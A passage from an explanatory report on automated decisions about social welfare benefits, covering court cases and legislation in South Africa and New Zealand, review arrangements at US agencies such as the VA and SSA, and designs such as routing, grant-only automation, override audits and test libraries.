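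In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security. In Gaffley's view, the case doesn't make automated decisions unlawful in themselves, but governments must monitor them to make sure they respect constitutional rights.

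If the regulations had still required officers to treat every deposit as income, an officer would have refused the woman too. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process, but the 2022 regulations also lowered the income limit, which may explain part of it.

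The government appealed. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), which reproduces Gaffley's commentary, links to a notice scheduling the hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal for 25 August 2026. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so the High Court's ruling would not by itself stop the checks while the appeal was pending.

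### New Zealand's general power to automate

In 2023, New Zealand's welfare ministry gained the power to automate only the treatment of some child support payments, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 greatly widens that power. Parliament passed the bill under urgency on 29 May, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), and it became law on 4 June.

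New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, amends section 363A of the Social Security Act 2018, which lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make decisions or exercise powers under specified provisions. The bill extends the section to welfare programmes outside legislation and repeals the list of subjects that had limited its use. The ministry told the broadcaster RNZ that the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, but the amendments don't rule this out.

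In return, the ministry must have a standard for automated decisions that covers seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight. It must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, but it approves the standard itself. The bill doesn't say what protection the standard must give on any of these topics. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* objects that the ministry can change the standard without Parliament and can decide for itself which decisions are "straightforward".

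The current standard, in New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), is stronger than this criticism might suggest. Human decision-makers must review any automated decision that someone challenges, and they must have the power to correct it and to look beyond the decision the software made. A reviewer could consider a fact that wasn't among the software's inputs. If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process, it must add "substantial human involvement", a term the standard doesn't define. The ministry's chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard.

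The ministry has good reasons to automate some of this work. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026) says that many of the millions of decisions the agency makes each year are simple, and that manual processing can cause delays. If someone confirms online that nothing has changed, a computer can renew their benefit immediately.

But the ministry also uses computers to stop payments. A further notice in the New Zealand Gazette allows automated reviews, from 1 July 2026, of benefits for people who care for orphans or for children whose parents can't support them. The software can suspend a carer's benefit if she doesn't respond in time. (The notice cites the subsection that the bill as introduced would have repealed, so it is unclear whether Parliament changed that clause or the ministry cited the old law.)

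The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement for Parliament, says people get at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. For most benefits, the ministry cancels the payment if they still haven't responded after eight weeks. But if someone has reported no change in certain circumstances for three years, staff must consider whether they need more information before the benefit continues. A computer can therefore stop payments to someone whose letters are going to an old address, although a human has to look at cases where the ministry might be paying too much.

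Automation may make few mistakes when checking whether a reply has arrived, because that takes little judgement, but finding out why a reply hasn't arrived takes more. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the added safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the ministry's power.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Law or standard | Must a human take part before the decision? | What must that person have? | What can the claimant get afterwards? |
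|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* (US welfare payments) | Yes, before payments stop | The recipient's own evidence and the power to decide | Written reasons |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not if legislation authorises automation | Authority and competence to change the result, under regulators' guidelines | Depends on that legislation |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight, but not necessarily of each case | Power to override, training and support | An explanation of the tool's role |
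| UK 2025 Act | No, for most decisions | "Meaningful" involvement, if the decision is not to count as automated | Human intervention, if it does count as automated |
| US merit staffing rules | Yes, for most eligibility decisions | A job obtained on merit | Nothing under these rules, though other laws provide hearings |
| New Zealand's 2026 standard | No | Not applicable | A human reviewer who can correct the decision and look beyond it |

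An officer's power to change a result is a stronger safeguard than her signature, but she can use it only if she learns that the result is wrong. None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. *Goldberg* comes closest to guaranteeing her the information she needs, because it requires her to hear from the recipient. It is also the most expensive approach, and governments could hardly hold hearings for the millions of renewals that nobody disputes.

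The reviewer in New Zealand's standard has broad powers, and her review costs less because she deals only with decisions that people challenge. Like an appeal, it doesn't help people who don't come forward, and those who do have to wait. If the software wrongly stops the grandmother's payments, a reviewer can restore the money, but the family has to manage without it until then.

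## Which arrangements put judgement where it is needed?

None of these laws settles how an agency should choose which claims officers review. A common proposal is to let the tool decide the claims it handles reliably and send the doubtful ones to people.

### Sending doubtful cases to officers

Many machine learning models give a probability with each answer, which serves as a measure of confidence. An agency can set a threshold, say 95%, so that the tool decides the claims above it and officers decide the rest.

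A more elaborate method, called learning to defer, also considers how well officers would do, since there is little point in referring a doubtful claim if they would do no better than the tool. For a claim with recorded facts $x$, developers estimate the chance $t(x)$ that the tool is right and the chance $h(x)$ that an officer would be right. The system refers the claim if

$$h(x) - t(x) > m$$

where $m$ is the smallest gain in accuracy that the agency thinks worth an officer's time. To estimate $h(x)$, developers need past claims that officers decided and for which somebody later established the right answer. Selective labels make such claims scarce.

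In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the tool alone got 2,000 of the 5,000 unusual claims wrong and 1,900 of the 95,000 routine ones. Suppose the agency adds a router, which is software that chooses who decides each claim. It sends officers 70% of the unusual claims and 10% of the routine ones. Officers get 85% of these unusual claims right and 90% of the routine ones. (They would get 94% of all routine claims right, but the referred ones tend to be harder.) The errors on unusual claims are then

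$$3{,}500 \times 0.15 + 1{,}500 \times 0.40 = 1{,}125$$

and those on routine claims are

$$9{,}500 \times 0.10 + 85{,}500 \times 0.02 = 2{,}660$$

| Arrangement | Claims officers decide | Errors, unusual | Errors, routine | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 100,000 | 750 | 5,700 | 6,450 |
| Tool alone | 0 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| Tool with this router | 13,000 | 1,125 | 2,660 | 3,785 |
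| Tool with a perfect router | 5,000 | 750 | 1,900 | 2,650 |

The router prevents 44% of the errors on unusual claims, but total errors fall by only 3%. Overall accuracy rises only from 96.1% to 96.2%, so an agency that tracked just that figure might scrap the router as a waste of officers' time.

Errors on routine claims rise because officers take over 9,500 claims that the tool would mostly have got right. This estimate assumes that the tool is as accurate on the referred routine claims as on the others. That is probably too pessimistic, because a good router would pick out the claims that the tool gets wrong. If half of the tool's 1,900 routine errors were among the referred claims, officers would make no more mistakes on those claims than the tool would, and total errors would fall to 3,025.

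The bigger weakness is that 1,500 unusual claims never reach an officer. A tool calculates its confidence from the recorded facts, so the figure describes how claims with the same facts usually turn out. Suppose 97 of every 100 past claimants who ticked "resigned", and whose employers agreed, had left without good cause. A model trained on those records would refuse the hotel cleaner's claim with 97% confidence. That figure would be accurate for the group, but she is among the 3% who had good cause. With a 95% threshold, her claim would not go to an officer.

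Rule engines usually have no confidence figure. An agency can write referral rules for them instead, such as sending every resignation to an adjudicator. It can also let claimants refer themselves by ticking a box on the form if none of the options describes their situation. The cleaner might tick it, but she might also leave it blank because she thinks "resigned" is accurate.

The US Social Security Administration has used predictions more cautiously. Glaze and colleagues describe a model that used administrative data to estimate the chance that a pending disability claim would succeed. Staff generally took the most promising claims first but did not see the estimates, which might have influenced them. Officials said that the model predicted too many awards but was useful for moving likely ones up the queue. The agency also temporarily grouped similar appeals into small batches so that staff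 could deal with the same issue several times in a row. This appeared to reduce processing time and the need to redo cases.

Neither scheme had a controlled test. But a mistaken prediction affected only how soon someone looked at a claim, so it is safer to use an unreliable score to order the queue than to decide claims. Claimants wrongly placed at the back still wait longer.

### Software that can grant but never refuse

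The hotel cleaner would be safer if the tool could not refuse her claim, however high its confidence. Under grant-only automation, software awards a benefit if the claim passes every check, and officers decide all other claims.

Social Security Scotland uses automated decisions only when the outcome favours the claimant, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. For the Scottish Child Payment, software makes the award if the application meets the criteria. Otherwise a caseworker assesses the application. Families who get this payment can also receive grants automatically when a child reaches nursery or school age. Families who don't get it have to apply for the grants. They haven't been refused anything, but no caseworker looks at their circumstances unless they apply.

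The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a similar system for the families of veterans who died because of their military service. Software extracts information from scanned documents, such as the death certificate, and applies fixed rules. It can award a monthly benefit and send the letter without human involvement. Staff handle every claim it can't grant. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 awards made in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the awards examined, but nine led to wrong payments.

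The nine errors in the sample suggest that about 420 of all 8,100 awards (5%) had wrong payments, worth $6.7 million in total. Nine is too few for a precise estimate, and the 90% confidence interval runs from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The inspector general therefore reported cautious minimums of 2% of awards and $2.7 million. The central estimate averages about $825 for every award the system made. That might be a reasonable price for paying bereaved families faster, but the review didn't measure how often staff make the same mistakes or how much their time would have cost.

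WFDD (2026), a US public radio station, reports a case in which the VA had already accepted that a veteran's hypertension (high blood pressure) was connected to military service. The death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, but the system granted the claim. This is the reverse of the cleaner's problem, since the software misread an apparently simple case in the family's favour. A mistaken award can still hurt the family if the agency later asks for the money back.

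The $6.7 million also includes underpayments. The system sometimes set the wrong start date, and it failed to pay some surviving spouses the extra money they were due for a carer. So software that can't refuse a claim can still underpay it, and the family may not notice because the claim was approved. An agency could reduce this risk by having the software award the basic amount immediately and an officer check afterwards whether any extra is due.

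Almost all the decisions or letters had legal or procedural faults as well. At least 7,000 letters left out "favourable findings", such as confirmation that the veteran had qualifying service, which normally bind the VA in later decisions about the same family. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, but the VA closed the report that month without changing anything. Its quality checklist for automated awards did not cover these faults. The VA argued correctly that rule-based software lacks the human variation that checklists for manual work are used to catch, but the software repeats a faulty rule in every case the rule covers. The inspector general reviewed 20 more awards from autumn 2025 and found that similar errors were still occurring.

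Involving an officer might not have prevented the wrong payments. In another VA scheme, software compiled veterans' blood pressure readings into a summary and staff made the final decision. Fox News reports that incomplete data in the summaries led to several incorrect decisions.

Grant-only automation might also change how officers see claimants. If every claim an officer reviews has already failed an automatic check, she may start to expect most to deserve refusal. Nobody seems to have studied this in Scotland or at the VA. An agency could guard against it by also sending officers some claims that passed, as the DWP does with low-risk requests for advances.

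### Software that checks the officer's decision

In another arrangement, the officer decides first and software then checks for mistakes. The Social Security Administration (SSA) does this in disability appeals with a program called Insight. Disability decisions must contain certain findings in a fixed order, so Insight can extract each finding from the text and compare it with the others and with the claimant's records. If a decision cites a rule for a particular age group, for example, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. Staff in hearing offices use it on drafts, and staff at the Appeals Council use it on decisions that judges have already issued. Insight flags possible problems but does not recommend an outcome.

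This suits the kind of error that SSA found most often, in which adjudicators skipped a step inadvertently. An audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), gives the results of an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals level:

| Cases handled by analysts | With Insight | Without Insight |
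|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases with Insight also took 4.7 days less on average. But analysts chose when to use it, and did so 55 to 60% of the time, so part of the difference may be because better analysts used it more or because analysts used it on easier cases. Some of the extra recorded errors could also be false alarms, although SSA found that two kinds of flag were correct more than 86% of the time.

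In the inspector general's survey, 203 of the 274 people who had used Insight found its flags useful, while 55 thought they were inaccurate. One user had found several legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged. SSA had extended Insight to hearing offices partly to reduce the number of decisions the Appeals Council sent back to judges, but did not track whether that number fell. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluation of Insight's effects as limited.

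Insight analyses the written decision and basic facts about the claim, but not the medical evidence. A judge who misunderstood a doctor's report could therefore write a consistent decision that raised no flags, and might be reassured by that. Even so, the judge has to form her own view before the software comments on it, which makes it harder for her to accept a wrong answer without thinking. An unemployment agency could use the same idea to flag any refusal in which the adjudicator had not recorded why the claimant resigned.

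### Override records

An agency can learn where its tool goes wrong by studying officers' overrides. The VA's disability rating software gives warnings and calculates suggested ratings, and staff can override either if they enter a justification. They did so about 50,800 times between April and September 2024, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026).

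About 90% of these overrides were warranted, which is far more than the half needed for overrides to reduce errors overall. "Warranted" here means consistent with the rules, and the review did not count the times when staff should have overridden the software but didn't. The results also varied greatly by type:

| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against another medical examination | 660 | 73% |
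| Warning against counting the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 18% |
| Three other kinds of warning or suggestion | 24,100 | None in a sample of 46 |

In one unwarranted override, a staff member counted the same foot pain under two conditions, which led to an overpayment of about $3,700. An unnecessary examination also costs money and can force a veteran to relive a traumatic event.

The last row of the table conflicts with the VA's own evaluation, which found that only about 64% of changes to a suggested disability rating, one of these three kinds of override, were accurate. The inspector general reviewed 24 such changes and found all of them warranted. If the true rate had been 64%, the chance of all 24 being warranted would have been $0.64^{24}$, or about 1 in 45,000. The two reviews probably applied different standards, which could easily happen because the VA had no published guidance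 on what counts as a valid justification.

The VA once had a better system, in which quality teams reviewed overrides and told staff when they had made a mistake. It began in January 2018, but the VA dropped it 13 months later after finding that the records were difficult to sort and most overrides were correct. All four offices the inspector general visited still had unreviewed overrides from 2017 or 2018, and one had more than 15,000 waiting. Some staff assumed their overrides were accurate because nobody had told them otherwise. The VA has now agreed to publish guidance and bring back individual feedback.

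The VA's software prompts staff for a reason only when they disagree with it, so agreeing is less work. An agency could remove this incentive by asking for reasons for agreement too, at least in a random sample of cases. The most useful reasons state a fact that someone can check, such as "the hotel closed her housing". If several adjudicators gave that reason, the designers would know which question to add to the form. But busy officers may paste the same sentence into every file.

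An agency could also ask the officer for a provisional answer before showing her the tool's result. It would then know how often the result changed her mind and, if the right answer later emerged, whether the change was an improvement. The evidence for this design comes largely from medicine and laboratory experiments, so that it would improve benefit decisions is an inference. The two child welfare studies in Colorado don't show whether it would, because neither varied when teams saw the score.

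Whichever order it chooses, the agency needs to follow up a sample of overridden cases and a sample of cases in which the officer agreed. Without both, it can't tell whether overridden cases turned out unusually well or badly. It also has to actively look for outcomes, or selective labels will hide some of the officer's mistakes.

### Tests with known answers

Overrides, successful appeals and advisers' complaints can supply cases for a test library, a collection of difficult cases with agreed answers. The agency runs the tool on the whole collection before launch and after every update. A case like the one with pulmonary hypertension would show whether the software was matching a word instead of a diagnosis. Pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact are especially useful, because the tool should give them different answers.

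Testers should start from a written account of the person's life and fill in the form as the claimant would. They will then discover that the form has nowhere to record the closure of the hotel cleaner's housing. If they start from a completed record marked "resigned", her claim will look like any other resignation.

Officers need this kind of test as well. Social Security News (2026), a blog, quotes a finding that SSA staff overlooked several exceptions to the penalty for late enrolment in part of the Medicare health insurance programme. As a result, the agency's systems wrongly charged about $12 million. These exceptions, such as having health cover through an employer's group plan, would be good additions to a library of test cases.

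A library of test cases contains only problems that somebody has already thought of. Developers may adjust the tool until it passes those particular cases, so the agency should keep some secret. Because the cases are deliberately difficult, the pass rate isn't an estimate of the tool's accuracy in ordinary use.

An agency can test whether officers catch errors in practice by adding invented claims with wrong results to their normal queues and counting how many they correct. If officers correct 120 of 200 planted errors, they are catching 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Airport security managers test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The California SNAP experiment deliberately used wrong advice, and a software fault in Allegheny County had a similar effect by accident, but neither was a planned test of officers in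 their daily work.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. An officer who spots an impossible date of birth may still not notice that an exception has been left out. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, officers may become more alert than usual, making the review process look better than it is. The agency should use invented claimants, or at least have a reliable way to withdraw the planted result before it affects anyone's money.

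Planted errors measure the officer, whereas a random audit of routine decisions can find faults in the tool that nobody has imagined. It serves the same purpose as random inspections of low-risk kitchens. If a fault affects 1% of automated awards, rechecking 300 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one affected award:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

With a rule engine, one example of an error may be enough for the agency to trace the faulty rule and search for everyone it affected. An officer's mistake is harder to trace this way. The agency should report the results separately for each type of claim it can identify, and the auditors should contact some of the claimants.

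### Time, training and loss of skill

Most of these arrangements leave officers with fewer but harder claims, and an agency can easily underestimate how long those claims take. Suppose a routine claim takes an officer 10 minutes and an unusual one takes an hour. When officers decided all 100,000 claims in the worked example, the average was 12.5 minutes. The router now sends them 9,500 routine claims and 3,500 unusual ones, and the average is now 23.5 minutes. Officers have 13% as many claims as before but 24% as much work. If the agency cut staff in proportion to the number of claims, the remaining officers would have about half the time they needed.

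Some agencies are under pressure to cut staff. US states are adopting AI partly to reduce caseloads, and advocates see little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). At a congressional hearing in July 2026, a VA official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, replied that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She also said that the new tools often produce incorrect information and that the VA punishes examiners who miss production targets, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. These are an opposition politician's claims, not measurements, but that combination would discourage anyone from checking a result carefully. An expert task force has also warned SSA not to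 cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap before safeguards are in place, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits Releases First Report*.

SSA's appeals office had earlier used its efficiency gains differently, by moving about 6% of its staff into long-term data projects. Glaze and colleagues report that cases completed per staff member rose from 94 in 2009 to 161 in 2017, after the office introduced performance standards, reorganised its work and improved training. An employee who worked on appeals proposed and developed Insight, so people who had decided cases could help to design the software that checked them.

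Officers may also lose the skill to review difficult claims if software takes all the easy ones. They probably learn what an ordinary claim looks like by handling hundreds of them, and this may be how they notice when a new claim is odd. The evidence that people lose skills they no longer practise comes mainly from other fields, such as aviation and medicine. It is reasonable to expect something similar in benefits offices, but none of the benefits studies described earlier followed officers for long enough to find out.

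The limited evidence from casework is mixed. Experience from before the tool may have helped the Allegheny County workers, but it made little difference among the California caseworkers. SSA's appeals office cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five by changing how it taught them, so good training may replace some of the practice that automation removes. Training for reviewers should also cover what data the tool uses, which some Douglas County caseworkers misunderstood.

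An agency could give officers a random share of the claims that its tool would normally decide alone, which would both protect their skills and audit the tool. In the worked example, the tool decides the 87,000 claims left after referral. If officers also decided 2% of these without seeing the tool's answer, the extra 1,740 claims would add about 6% to their workload. About 30 of those claims would be unusual ones that the router had missed, and the tool would have got about 12 of them wrong.
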